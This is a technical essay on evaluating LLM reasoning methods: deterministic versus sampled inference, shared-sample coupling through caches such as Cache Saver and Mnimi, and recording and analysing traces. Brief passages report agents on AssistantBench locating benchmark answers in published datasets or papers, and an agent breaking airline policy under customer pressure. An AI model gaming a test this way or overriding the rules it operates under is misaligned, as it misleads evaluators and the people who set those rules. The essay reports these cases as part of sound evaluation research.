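Joshi and colleagues object to forcing a language model to give a single reply, because the model defines a probability distribution over replies and a single reply hides what an evaluation should measure. They report that greedy evaluation misses rare dangerous replies and abilities that appear in only some samples. It also weakens self-consistency and Tree of Thoughts, which need varied attempts.

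Greedy scores can mislead. A model may solve a problem in only 40% of sampled attempts but get it right with greedy decoding, which then scores 100% on that problem. It may solve another problem in 60% of samples but fail with greedy decoding, which then scores 0%. Repeating the greedy runs on a deterministic server would not reveal either discrepancy, because the results would be the same every time.

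This is an argument against judging a model by one greedy reply, though, not against deterministic servers. A server with batch-invariant kernels can still sample at temperature 0.7. Five seeds will normally produce five different chains of thought, which self-consistency can count as separate votes, and rerunning those seeds later will reproduce the same chains. Horace He used such a setup for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own sampled replies. Joshi and colleagues distinguish intentional sampling from numerical variation early in their paper, but much of their case against "deterministic inference" concerns greedy decoding.

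They also distinguish three kinds of stability. Bitwise determinism means every run gives identical output. Distributional reproducibility means the frequencies of different outputs stay the same, even if single outputs differ. Semantic stability means the meaning or the result stays the same when the wording changes. They want to prioritize distributional reproducibility and semantic stability, but they accept that bitwise determinism is valuable for debugging, regression tests and some scientific audits.

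That order of priorities is sensible for comparing reasoning methods. A method's average score depends on the distribution of its replies, and experimenters can estimate that average only by running the method with many seeds. Yuan and colleagues likewise recommend several sampled runs with error bars for experimenters who have enough compute, and FP32 for those who can run only a single greedy evaluation.

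Exact repetition is useful for diagnosis. Suppose a researcher changes a parser to remove "= 24" from the end of an expression. On a deterministic server with the same seeds, only attempts in which a reply contained "= 24" should change. If any other puzzle's score changes, the new parser has a side effect. On an ordinary server, several puzzles' scores might change even with the old parser, so the researcher couldn't tell which changes the new one caused. For AI agents in general, Hydari and Iqbal recommend seeded runs for diagnosis and repeated runs for measuring how a system behaves in use.

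Seeded runs are useful for diagnosis only if everything else in the experiment also stays fixed, including documents, tool results and the clock. A commercial model may still give different replies under these conditions, so an exact repetition has to use stored replies.

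## Giving competing methods the same random samples

Stored replies can also make a comparison of two reasoning methods more precise. An experimenter can give both methods the same model replies wherever they send the model the same prompt, so that neither does better because it got luckier replies to those prompts. This is called coupling, and people who run simulations know the idea as common random numbers. To compare two ways of managing a queue, for example, they have the same simulated customers arrive at the same times in both.

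### How coupling makes a difference easier to measure

Let X and Y be the scores of two methods in one run. The variance of the difference between them is

Var(X − Y) = Var X + Var Y − 2 Cov(X, Y)

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive if the two methods tend to have their good runs together, and zero if their runs are independent.

Suppose two methods' scores each have a standard deviation of 4 points across runs. If the runs are independent, the variance of the difference between the scores is 16 + 16 = 32, so its standard deviation is 5.7 points. If giving both methods the same random samples produces a correlation of 0.75, the covariance is 0.75 × 4 × 4 = 12. The variance of the difference then falls to 32 − 2 × 12 = 8, and its standard deviation to 2.8 points. Because the standard deviation is halved, a quarter as many runs give the same precision, for example 10 runs of each method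 with shared samples instead of 40 independent ones.

If the two methods' results have the same standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). Coupling therefore saves a fraction ρ of the runs that independent samples would need for the same precision. It doesn't change the expected difference, so it doesn't favour either method.

Chain of thought and a five-way self-consistency vote that use the same prompt illustrate how large the correlation might be for real methods. Suppose a single chain of thought answers a question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. The vote is then right 68% of the time. With coupling, the single chain of thought is also the first of the five votes, so the vote is right 82% of the time when that chain is right and 48% when it is wrong. The correlation between the two methods' results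 is 0.36, and coupling reduces the number of runs needed to measure their difference on this question by about 36%.

### Why one stored reply per prompt is not enough

The simplest cache stores one reply for each prompt and returns it whenever the prompt comes up again. *Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows* (Dai, Jia and colleagues, 2025) says that LangChain, a popular framework for building applications on language models, has a cache of this kind. Such a cache saves money, but many reasoning methods rely on different replies to the same prompt.

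With the simple cache, self-consistency's votes would all be copies of one reply, as with the Hugging Face cache. A method that rejects a faulty program and asks for another would get the same program back. Tree search would lose its ability to explore. Suppose a search asks for one next step at a time, and each reply has a 30% chance of being the step that leads to 24. Five independent requests have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of producing that step at least once. With the cache, the chance stays at 30% however many times the search asks. The three ratings of each partial solution would also be identical, as they usually are at temperature zero.

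### Cache Saver

*Cache Saver* (Potamitis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) describes a cache that avoids this problem. For each combination of prompt and sampling settings, the cache stores a list of replies instead of just one. It divides requests into namespaces, and an experimenter comparing methods gives each method its own. Within a namespace, the cache never uses a stored reply twice, but other namespaces can use the same replies. ReasonBENCH uses Cache Saver and was written in part by three of its developers.

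A counter records how many replies to a prompt each namespace has used. If a namespace has used u replies, asks for n more, and the list holds L, the number of new replies the model has to generate is

new = max(0, u + n − L)

The paper illustrates this with three searches that send the same prompt:

| Request | Used before | From the list | Newly generated | Replies received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
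| Search 1 asks for three | 0 | 0 | 3 | R1, R2, R3 |
| Search 2 asks for two | 0 | 2 | 0 | R1, R2 |
| Search 3 asks for four | 0 | 3 | 1 | R1, R2, R3, R4 |
| Search 1 asks for two more | 3 | 1 | 1 | R4, R5 |

The model generates five replies, but the searches receive eleven in total because different searches can share a reply. No reply is reused within a search, so each search still gets independent replies, as it would without a cache.

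Searches 1 and 2 begin with an empty list, known as a cold start, and send five separate requests at about the same time. Cache Saver's batcher collects requests until it has enough or a time limit runs out. A deduplicator then merges identical requests from the same namespace, so search 1 makes one request for three replies and search 2 makes one for two. This saves money even without reuse, because many providers charge for the prompt only once when they return several replies to it. Finally, a lock on each prompt prevents the two searches from generating separate replies at the same moment, so the model receives a single request for three replies.

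Search 3 illustrates a warm start, in which the list already holds three replies and the model has to generate only the fourth.

Cache Saver also sorts the requests in each batch by a fixed identifier. Without this step, two parts of a search that send the same prompt could swap replies between runs, depending on which request arrived first. Potamitis and colleagues guarantee the order only when all pending requests fit into one batch. If a slow connection splits them across two batches, a replay could still take a different path.

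### Two searches on the same tree

Suppose breadth-first and depth-first Tree of Thoughts use the same prompts and both start from 4, 5, 6 and 10. With coupling, both get the same list of next steps from their first proposal prompt. Depth-first search may go straight to the leftover numbers 5, 6 and 6, while breadth-first search gets there after looking at several other states. Both still receive the same proposals for that state.

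If the proposals omit 5 × 6 = 30, both searches miss it. Without coupling, one search might get a list that includes the step and the other a list that doesn't, and the first would look better by luck. If either search requests proposals from 5, 6 and 6 a second time, it gets the same second list that the other would get. In effect, the model's replies define one large tree, and the searches can differ in which parts they visit.

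The group that maintains Cache Saver, au-clan, argues in a blog post that shared samples make comparisons fairer because every method is tested on identical generations. However, two methods receive identical generations only for prompts that both send. If breadth-first search expands a state that depth-first search never reaches, the model's replies at that state affect only breadth-first search.

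### What the Cache Saver experiments found

Potamitis and colleagues tested the cache with five multi-step methods on five of the ReasonBENCH tasks. They report that about half of all prompts were duplicates. The share ranged from 91% for Reasoning via Planning to 26% for ReAct, with 75% for both Fleet of Agents and Tree of Thoughts and 61% for the tree search ReST-MCTS*. These five figures average 66%, so the overall estimate of one half probably weights the runs differently.

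If a method sends the same prompt twice in one namespace, it needs two independent replies, so the duplicate can save only the cost of reading the prompt. This probably explains why methods run on their own had 52% duplicate prompts but cost only 21% less. Savings were larger when experiments could share replies, at 36% across different methods and 45% across variants of one method.

A separate experiment measured the cost of common research jobs on three tasks. With the cache, trying 27 settings of Tree of Thoughts cost about a sixth as much, testing Fleet of Agents with parts removed cost 60% less, and comparing three methods cost half as much. Averaged over all methods, tasks and models, Cache Saver reduced costs by about 25%. These figures describe what the experimenter pays, not the cost to charge to each method.

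The researchers tested Fleet of Agents with parts of Cache Saver turned off and found that reusing stored replies saved more than merging requests did. This is puzzling because a run that uses one namespace and starts with an empty cache has no stored replies it may reuse. The test may have used smaller namespaces or a cache that already held replies.

An experimenter can save more money by giving each puzzle its own namespace, so that two puzzles that lead to the same leftover numbers share replies. Potamitis and colleagues found no detectable change in quality when they did this, but they recommend one namespace per benchmark for strict independence. A single namespace is also better for measuring uncertainty. If two puzzles share a bad rating, they may fail together, and a standard error that treats them as independent will be too small.

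To check that the cache did not distort scores, the team ran each method ten times with it and ten times without it, on both GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 4 Scout. The score intervals with and without the cache overlapped, but ten runs could miss a small shift. The cache's design is a better reason to trust it, because within a namespace every reply is an independent draw from the same distribution the model would sample from without the cache.

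The main experiments did not measure how strongly the scores of different methods were correlated. They therefore provide good evidence that coupling saves money, but not that it makes the estimated difference between two reasoning methods more precise.

### Mnimi and the choice between repeating and resampling

Dai and colleagues object that namespaces are too rigid. Their alternative, Mnimi, also stores a list of replies for each prompt, but the programmer chooses how each part of a program reads it. Every call through a "Repeatable" reference to the model starts at the beginning of the list, while every call through an "Independent" reference continues where the last one stopped.

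In their example, the model is prompted to choose a number between 1 and 1,000. A program with a Repeatable reference requests one number and gets 131. It then requests two and gets 131 and 561. After switching to an Independent reference, it requests two numbers and gets 131 and 561 again, since it hasn't used them through this reference yet. The next request for two gives 452 and 980.

Some programs need to reuse a model's earlier replies in some places and get new ones in others. SpecFix, a tool that rewrites ambiguous descriptions of programming tasks, scores a description by having a model write 20 programs and 10 tests for it. The same description should always get the same programs and tests, because otherwise its score would change by chance while SpecFix compared it with others. But when SpecFix rejects a rewritten description and asks for another, it needs a new reply. Cache Saver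 never reuses a reply within a namespace, so it can't keep the scores stable by itself.

The criticism is correct, but a method can work around the problem fairly easily by keeping its own table of scores and looking up any state it has already rated. Mnimi and Cache Saver can both give competing methods the same replies. If two methods have separate Independent references to one stored list in Mnimi, both start with the first reply, as they would in two Cache Saver namespaces. Mnimi's main advantage is that the code explicitly marks which calls should repeat.

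Dai and colleagues tested Mnimi by running SpecFix on 100 programming problems with GPT-4.1 mini at temperature 1. The model calls cost:

| Programs and tests per description | Without stored replies | First run with stored replies | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 10 | $1.10 | – | $0 |
| 40 and 10 | $1.68 | $0.84 | $0 |
| 20 and 20 | $1.36 | $0.11 | $0 |

The first row's run filled the cache, so the later runs called the model only for additional programs or tests. A replay reproduced the results byte for byte without contacting the provider. In the original run, model calls had taken about 29 minutes.

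Researchers can therefore test a changed parser on identical replies, even with a commercial model, as long as the prompts stay exactly the same. If a prompt contains the current date, a replay the next day will match no stored reply and will call the model again.

### Sharing randomness between different models

To couple two different models, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, use the same random numbers to pick each model's tokens. A cache of replies can't couple them, because each model needs to write its own text. Software that samples by adding random noise to each token's score can add the same noise for both models. Whenever the models assign the same probabilities, they then pick the same token. In practice, the experimenter runs both models with the same seed, which adds no overhead.

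Suppose a question has two possible answers, and model A is right 50% of the time and model B 60%. With shared noise, B is right whenever A is, and also in another 10% of cases. The difference between their scores then has a variance of 0.09, compared with 0.49 for independent draws, so coupling needs less than a fifth as many samples for the same precision.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that coupling reduces the variance when the answer must be one of two tokens. They prove the same for any set of single-token answers if the models are similar enough. Their proofs don't cover long chains of reasoning, where the texts soon diverge and the same noise applies to different sentences.

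In the paper's main benchmark experiment, two Llama models with about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions on college computer science. Coupling needed 40% fewer samples to estimate the difference between them with an error of about 0.034. For more similar models, such as compressed versions of the same one, the reduction was as high as 75%. For very different models, the correlation was close to zero, so coupling made almost no difference. The paper's example comes from tests on math word problems and programming, where replies are longer.

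To use this approach, the experimenter needs access to the models' token probabilities. The models must also share a vocabulary, although the paper suggests a possible way around this requirement. Rounding on the server can still change a token.

### Coupling can change a ranking by wins

Coupling doesn't affect average scores, but it can affect how often one system beats another. In the two-answer example with independent draws, A alone is right in 20% of cases and B alone is right in 30%. With coupling, A alone is never right and B alone is right in 10%. B leads by 10 percentage points either way, but coupling produces more ties, so both win rates are lower.

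Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two questions in which this changes the order:

| | Chance of being right on question 1 | Chance of being right on question 2 | Average win rate, independent | Average win rate, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.155 | 0.053 |
| Model 2 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.157 | 0.023 |
| Model 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.162 | 0.030 |

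Model 1 has the highest average accuracy, at 0.70. It comes last by independent win rate and first by coupled win rate.

The change was smaller with real models. GPT-4o judged the replies of six Llama models to 500 questions, with ten seeds. With independent draws, the full 8-billion-parameter model and its 8-bit version were statistically tied for first place, with win rates of 0.386 and 0.383. With coupling, the full model was alone in first place, with a win rate of 0.367 compared with 0.356 for the 8-bit version.

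One argument for coupling methods, or giving them the same random samples, is that an apparent advantage under independent draws may come from the randomness of generation. But the coupled ranking isn't automatically the right one, since someone who asks two chatbots the same question normally sees independent replies. If answers are simply right or wrong, counting each tie as half a win avoids the issue, because the result then depends only on the difference in average accuracy and coupling can't change the ranking. A table that counts how many puzzles one reasoning method wins against another should treat ties this way, or at least state whether the methods shared samples.

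### When coupling does not help

Reasoning methods often send different prompts, which is the biggest obstacle to giving them the same samples. Direct answering and Tree of Thoughts may share no prompts, in which case a shared cache leaves their scores independent. Cache Saver matches prompts exactly, so even a small difference in wording prevents sharing. Two methods that start with the same prompt also stop sharing samples once they reach different states. Coupling is therefore most useful for variants of one method, such as a tree search that keeps three states and one that keeps five.

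Sharing samples can produce a negative correlation between two methods' scores. Suppose one method submits the model's first answer, and another asks the model to revise that answer. If the revision often repairs wrong answers but also spoils right ones, the second method will tend to fail when the first succeeds. If both methods' scores have a standard deviation of 4 points and the correlation is −0.25, the variance of the difference rises from 32 to 40, so the comparison needs 25% more runs than with independent samples. If a pilot experiment shows that the variance of the differences is larger than the sum of the two methods' variances, separate samples are better.

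To account for the coupling, the experimenter should subtract one method's score from the other's within each coupled run, then calculate the standard error from those differences. In the example with a correlation of 0.75, ten runs give a standard error of 0.9 points. Treating the two sets of scores as independent gives 1.8 points, which hides the precision gained from coupling. If the correlation is negative, the same mistake understates the uncertainty.

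Coupling improves the estimate of the difference between methods' scores, but each score is as uncertain as before. A lucky set of shared samples can raise all the scores together, so the methods may be ranked correctly and still all score too high.

A researcher who tunes a tree search by trying 27 settings on the same stored replies may pick the setting that best suits those particular replies. The final comparison should therefore use new questions and new replies.

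### Repeated runs that are only copies

A replay shows that a result is repeatable but not that it is replicable. This is obvious when someone replays an experiment on purpose, but easier to miss when a cache does it in the background.

An example in *Cache Saver*'s PyPI documentation runs a task in a namespace called `experiment_v1` and again in `experiment_v2`. The two sets of results are always identical, because the second namespace starts at the beginning of the stored lists. Restarting the program has the same effect. Someone who ran a method ten times, in namespaces `run_1` to `run_10`, would get ten copies of the first run and a standard deviation of zero.

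Other tools have the same problem. LangChain's evaluation service has a setting that stores the results of model calls on disk and reuses them when later experiments make identical calls. This is useful for testing code, but anyone who wants to measure run-to-run variance has to turn it off.

Partial copying is harder to notice than complete copying, which would produce a suspicious standard deviation of zero. Suppose some replies are shared and others are new, so that any two runs have a correlation of 0.5. Ten such runs contain as much information about the method's true average as 1.8 independent runs, and the usual formula would give a standard error less than a third of its true size.

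The solution is to give each repeat its own store, initially empty, and have all methods share it. The methods are then coupled within each repeat, while the repeats stay independent. This requires more model calls than sharing one store across all repeats, because the model has to generate new replies for each repeat. promptfoo, an open-source evaluation tool, adopted a similar rule in April 2026. *fix(cache): cache repeated evals by repeat index* (mldangelo-oai, 2026) keeps the cache on for repeated evaluations but separates its entries by repeat number.

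It is less clear how ReasonBENCH prevents copies. In the ReasonBENCH paper, Potamitis and colleagues write that Cache Saver stores model calls "across repeated experiments" to keep the many runs affordable. Taken literally, this would mean that repeated runs reuse the same replies. But they also write that their results reflect the variation users see when they call these models, which would be true only of new replies. Their software package has separate folders of scripts for single, repeated and cached runs, so the repeated runs may well bypass the shared store. Its documentation doesn't explain how each repeat gets its own replies. The sample command sets a "namespace ratio" to 0.0, but the documentation describes this option only as a way to control parallel execution.

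Most scores vary between runs, which rules out complete copying but not partial copying. Partial copying would make the published intervals too narrow. Anyone with the stored replies could check for it by comparing the model's replies to the first prompt of each puzzle across runs, since that prompt is always the same. At a temperature of 0.7, independent replies of a hundred words or more should rarely match exactly, so frequent matches would suggest copying.

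## Recording intermediate states

Readers need the replies themselves to check whether repeated runs share them, but published results rarely include them. A trace records the sequence of states, prompts, replies and scores in one attempt, so readers can also use it to follow a method from the question to its answer.

### Traces, answers and checkpoints

The Game of 24 search described earlier made 215 model calls for one puzzle. A final-answer log would have one line for all of them, containing the puzzle, the submitted expression and the verdict. That is enough to recompute an average or rescore the answers with a repaired checker, but not to tell how close a failed search came to a solution.

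The model's written reasoning is text inside a reply and leaves out the prompt, the ratings from other calls and the search code's decision to drop a state, so it is not a trace either.

A checkpoint lets the software resume an interrupted attempt. It must contain the surviving states, their scores, the budget spent so far and the current position of every random number generator, but it can omit the history. A full set of replies may not be enough to resume. If Fleet of Agents stops after its third round and the software restarts it with the original seed, the generator will repeat the draws of round one instead of continuing with those of round four.

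Hydari and Iqbal write one step of an agent as a chain:

S_r → Y_r → A_r → O_r → S_(r+1)

In step r, the agent is in state S_r, the model writes the output Y_r, the parser turns it into the action A_r, the environment returns the observation O_r, and the agent moves to a new state. If researchers record all of these, they can find the first step at which two runs differ and tell whether the model wrote a different output, the parser parsed the same output differently, or a tool returned a different result.

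### What to record for each call

| Field | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Parent state | Rebuilding the search tree and finding where it lost a solution |
| Exact prompt | Spotting leaked answers and missing instructions |
| Model version, provider and settings | Telling a change of method from a change of model |
| Raw reply and why it ended | Trying a repaired parser and counting replies that hit the length limit |
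| Parsed action or parser error | Separating the parser's failures from the model's |
| Evaluator score | Measuring how often the evaluator was right |
| State of the random number generator | Repeating or resuming the step |
| Input and output tokens | Recalculating the cost at other prices |
| Latency and retries | Estimating how long a user would wait |
| Whether the reply was new or cached | Charging each method for its own calls and finding copied runs |

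A state's contents don't always show how the search reached it, so the record also needs the parent state, which is easy to forget. For example, a search can reach the leftover numbers 6 and 30 by calculating 10 − 4 and then 5 × 6, or by doing the same two steps in the other order. Only the parent state shows which order the search used. Graph of Thoughts merges partial solutions, so it needs a list of parents for each state.

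The recorded prompt should be the finished text sent to the model, not the template. EleutherAI's harness once dropped the question from its RACE prompts, an error that would have been obvious in the finished text.

Recording the model's name alone is not enough. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenRouter could by default serve versions with different numerical precision under one name. Recording the provider and the time of each call at least lets others match a strange result to a known incident.

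Latency measurements are also hard to interpret without knowing how the evaluation was run. Kapoor and colleagues ran their evaluations on hundreds of machines at once and warn that rate limits may have added delays an ordinary user would not see.

Storing all the intermediate states takes few resources compared with generating them. By the earlier estimate, one tree search uses about 65,000 tokens per puzzle. Thirty runs over 100 puzzles would use about 194 million tokens, or less than a gigabyte of plain text.

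### Three failures with the same score

If steps that give negative numbers are excluded, four first steps from 4, 5, 6 and 10 can still lead to 24: 10 − 4, 10 − 6, 4 × 5 and 5 × 6. Breadth-first Tree of Thoughts could fail this puzzle in three separate attempts, scoring zero each time but producing three different traces.

**No useful proposal.** The model lists eight next steps, including 4 + 5 = 9, 6 − 4 = 2 and 10 ÷ 5 = 2, and all eight are dead ends. Rating the states more accurately or keeping more of them would not have helped. The method needs a wider range of proposals, perhaps from a second call or from a prompt that asks for every possible step.

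**A good state dropped.** The proposed steps include 10 − 4 = 6, but the model rates the leftovers 5, 6 and 6 once as "maybe" and twice as "impossible". The top rating gives 2 points, "maybe" gives 1 and "impossible" gives 0, so this state scores 1. The search keeps five others that score at least 2 and drops this one. The proposals were good enough, but the evaluator was wrong. More ratings, a better rating prompt or keeping more states might help.

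A parser can reject a correct answer. For example, the search keeps the right states and the model submits "5 × (10 − 4) − 6", but the parser accepts only an asterisk as the multiplication sign. This failure is not evidence about the search. The experimenter can repair the parser and rescore every method's stored answers without calling a model.

Rescoring works here because the error came at the end. If the parser had rejected a proposal in the first round, repairing the parser would lead the search to states it had never visited. There would be no stored replies for those states, so the experimenter would have to continue from that point with new calls.

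One trace explains one failure, so a diagnosis of the method needs counts over the whole benchmark. These invented figures are for two methods that each solve 40 of 100 puzzles:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| A useful first step is among the proposals | 80 | 45 |
| A useful state survives the first cut | 50 | 44 |
| The scorer accepts the final answer | 40 | 40 |

With these proposals, no evaluator could raise method B above 45 puzzles, while method A could in principle reach 80. Method A's actual gain would probably be smaller, because the puzzles on which it dropped a good state may also be harder to finish. Restarting the search from the dropped states would give a better estimate, and the trace records enough to do this.

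### Replacing the ratings with the truth

Potamitis and colleagues replaced the model's ratings on the Game of 24 with a perfect evaluator and left the three search methods otherwise unchanged. Scores rose and varied less between runs, which suggests that the model's ratings had been lowering the scores and making them less consistent.

They report that none of their changes to temperature, prompts, parsers or reasoning effort narrowed the spread, so they advise people who use search methods to improve the evaluator before adjusting the temperature.

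The mechanism is plausible, because a search cannot recover a state it has dropped. If only one path leads to 24 and the evaluator wrongly drops it 30% of the time in each of two rounds, the path survives 49% of the time, so whether the search solves that puzzle depends largely on chance. A perfect evaluator would remove this source of randomness.

Higher scores can also narrow the spread by themselves. If a method has an independent 50% chance of solving each of 100 puzzles, its score has a standard deviation of 5 points. At 95%, this falls to 2.2 points because the score has little room left to vary. Going from 20% to 50% would instead raise it from 4 to 5 points. To isolate the evaluator's effect, one would compare the change in spread with the change expected from the higher average alone.

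For most tasks, a program cannot calculate whether a partial solution can still lead to a correct answer, so the experiment is hard to repeat on, say, HotpotQA. Where a program can, researchers can also use stored traces to check the evaluator without running another search. They calculate whether each recorded state can still lead to a correct answer, compare the result with the model's rating, and count the good states that were rated low and the dead ends that were rated high.

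### Scores close to zero

Intermediate states are especially worth reading when a method scores almost nothing on a task. In ReasonBENCH, 14 combinations of method and task (26%) scored near zero, compared with 9 of 60 combinations of model and task (15%). Potatmitis and colleagues argue that a near-zero score for a model typically means that the task is too hard for it. When a method scores near zero but other methods do better with the same model, they argue, the result points to a failed search, a parser mismatch or a poor fit between method and task.

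Their main example is depth-first Tree of Thoughts. On the three tasks where its score collapsed, other methods using GPT-4.1 Nano scored between 0.05 and 0.47. A score of 0.47 is good evidence that the model could do the task, but a score of 0.05 is not.

The gap between 26% and 15% is weak evidence of a general difference between methods and models. It is about 1.5 standard errors even if every combination is treated as independent, and several of the failures come from one method. It is also doubtful that the explanation for models accounts for DeepSeek R1's zeros on sonnets. Reading a few of its replies would probably show whether a length limit or the parser caused the zeros, since a poem cut off partway is easy to tell from a finished poem that lacks the required words.

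Zeros also distort measures of stability. A method that fails every time has no spread in its scores, so it looks perfectly stable. When the average is just above zero, measures that divide by it make a method look unstable even if its scores barely vary. If a method averages 0.01, a run that scores 0.02 is 100% above the average, although the difference may be a single puzzle.

### Inspect's logs

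Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's harness, writes a log for every evaluation. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, the log contains the configuration, the solvers, the token counts, and the input, output, correct answer and score for each item. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* lists the fields the software records for a model call, including the messages, settings, output, retries, errors, completion time, and whether the call read from or wrote to a cache.

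This covers most of the table above, but the code for a search method has to record the search tree. Inspect gives each item a store for shared data, and UK AISI's *inspect_ai.util* explains that Inspect automatically adds any change in the store to the transcript. A solver that runs Tree of Thoughts should put its states and their parents in the store. Otherwise the log may contain 215 model calls with no explicit record of how they are related.

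By default, Inspect keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. The `--log-model-api` option keeps them for every call. It is worth using when comparing methods, because the first few calls may all be proposals, and the default log could then contain no raw ratings.

Long conversations can make logs very large, since each call repeats all earlier messages. If an agent adds 500 tokens in each of 100 turns, the new text totals 50,000 tokens, but the prompts total about 2.5 million. Since version 0.3.206, Inspect can store repeated messages once and compress the file better. UK AISI reports logs about ten times smaller on typical agent benchmarks.

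Inspect can also retry an interrupted evaluation. It reuses the results of completed items and runs the others again, so a half-finished search starts over. Items need fixed identifiers because, if the experimenter shuffles them outside Inspect and relies on automatic numbering, the software may match old results to the wrong questions.

Other tools can read these files. Meridian Labs' *Transcript API* loads messages and events from them for automated analysis, and Docent, a transcript reader from the research organisation Transluce, can import logs from the UK AI Security Institute's harness.

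### Sharing traces between groups

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is one of the larger public collections of traces. Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks in 21,730 attempts. They spent about $40,000 and shared all the logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls.

The logs led Kapoor and colleagues to a serious error in one of the methods. The official code for τ-Bench Airline (also written TAU-bench), a benchmark for customer service agents, includes an agent whose prompt contains worked examples, and some of those examples were tasks from the benchmark itself. Kapoor and colleagues dropped this agent from their analysis, but only after paying for its runs. Readers who saw only the scores could have attributed any lead it had over the general-purpose agent to a better method.

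Sharing is harder when every group uses its own format. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) collected results in 31 formats and proposed a common one, with converters for logs from HELM, EleutherAI's harness and Inspect. Each result has a summary file and, optionally, a second file with the prompts, outputs and tool calls for every item.

The collection also shows roughly how much information people normally leave out. Averaged over the 31 formats, only 23% of results include the temperature and 27% the platform that ran the model. Without such details, contradictory results are hard to explain. Published scores for the LLaMA 65B model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, include both 63.7 and 48.8 because they came from different evaluation harnesses.

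Batzner and colleagues used the item-level files to compare official HELM results with their own reruns of three models on 14 benchmarks. On a synthetic reasoning task, the Pythia model's official replies were empty and scored zero. In the rerun, Pythia produced text and got a low but nonzero score. On another benchmark, the same recipe selected different questions because the order of the data rows had changed. The files revealed both problems, but Batzner and colleagues caution that such records cannot always identify the cause if server details are missing.

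The common format only partly suits reasoning methods. It has layouts for a single exchange, a conversation and an agent that uses tools, but not for a tree. Tree of Thoughts would therefore need additional fields to link each state to its parent.

### How traces overturned a benchmark score

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 agents on the 50 tasks of τ-Bench Airline. Agents talk to a simulated customer, look up and change bookings in a database, and must follow the airline's written policy. The usual score is pass^5, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task five times out of five, averaged over the tasks. This measure is strict, since an agent with an independent 80% chance of success on each attempt would score only 33%.

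The researchers first looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, and for tasks on which stronger agents did worse than weaker ones. Two language models then read traces of failed runs, along with the policy and the answer key, and judged whether the agent or the task caused the failure. Finally, the researchers checked each task by hand.

Half of the tasks had faults. In nine, the answer key contradicted the policy, and in eight, the simulated customer had ambiguous instructions. The other eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading code, including one that marked correct actions as wrong. When Kirgis and colleagues removed the 25 faulty tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. If both averages weight all tasks equally, the agents' average pass^5 on the faulty tasks was about 1.6%.

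The corrected average may be somewhat too high. The search began with tasks that agents failed, and the two language models were told to consider only failed runs, so they would probably have missed a fault that let agents pass when they should have failed. However, a team at Amazon had already checked the same benchmark and flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of the 25, so most of the findings do not depend on one group's judgement.

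Faulty tasks make methods harder to compare even if they affect every method equally. If no method can pass half the tasks, a ten-point gap on the sound tasks shrinks to five points on the whole benchmark, so it takes more runs to detect.

Traces can also reveal differences between agents with similar scores. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash were about equal on pass^5, but on 13 tasks where the customer pushed for something the policy forbade, GPT-4 Turbo complied roughly four times as often.

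### Hidden reasoning

Some providers return only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it, so the trace omits most of the model's work. In ReasonBENCH, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 6,475 output tokens with direct prompts, far more than a short answer or a sonnet requires. If a provider withheld the reasoning, the trace of a failed Game of 24 attempt might contain only the four numbers, a wrong expression and a token count. A reader could not tell whether the model had overlooked the step 10 − 4 or had tried it and given up too early.

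Search methods that run outside the model are easier to inspect because their code stores the states between model calls, though the reasoning within each call may still be missing. Researchers who need all the reasoning can run an open-weight model themselves.

Even complete written reasoning is not a record of the computation that produced the answer. A model that has memorised a solution for 4, 5, 6 and 10 can still write out what looks like a search for it. To test whether a written step matters, a researcher can alter it and let the model continue. If the step is changed to 10 − 4 = 7 and the model still gives the correct expression without comment, it probably did not depend on that step, although it may have corrected the error silently. This test requires an interface that lets the user write the beginning of the model's reply.

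In a tree search, the trace shows part of the reason the code dropped a state. It dropped the state 5, 6 and 6 because that state's ratings added up to 1 and five other states had more points. It remains uncertain why the model wrote "impossible", even if the model gave a reason.

### Errors in reading traces

Nobody can read billions of tokens, so researchers use language models to search traces for particular events. These graders make mistakes. On τ-Bench Airline, GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered faulty, but also flagged 12 sound ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and wrongly flagged nine. Relying on GPT-5 alone would have put the share of faulty tasks at 70% instead of 50%.

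How accurate the grader must be depends on the purpose. When researchers are looking for a few rare events, such as an agent deleting a database, they can check every flagged trace by hand, so they mainly need the grader not to miss any. To report how often something happens, they need to know both the grader's false positive and false negative rates. Kirgis and colleagues recommend writing a precise rubric and comparing the grader's labels with human ones on traces not used to develop the rubric.

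Even accurate labels can lead to wrong conclusions about causes. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed when they checked their results with tools. Checking may have helped, but agents may also have had more opportunity to check on easier tasks. To test whether checking helps, one would have to run the same agent with and without it, much as Potatmitis and colleagues changed only the evaluator.

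### Traces that give away the test

A published trace contains the question and often the answer. On AssistantBench, which tests web agents, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent had located the correct answers in the published dataset or in a paper. Agents could also find answers in public traces, and developers may train later models on those traces.

Kirgis and colleagues propose removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. This protects the benchmark, but fewer people can check the result. With generated problems, such as those from Reasoning Gym, researchers can publish everything and use a new seed for the next comparison.

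## How many runs a comparison needs

When two reasoning methods are run ten times each, one will almost always have a higher average. Whether that lead means anything depends on how much the averages would change in a repeat of the experiment, which can be estimated from the item-level scores in the traces alone.

### Items and runs

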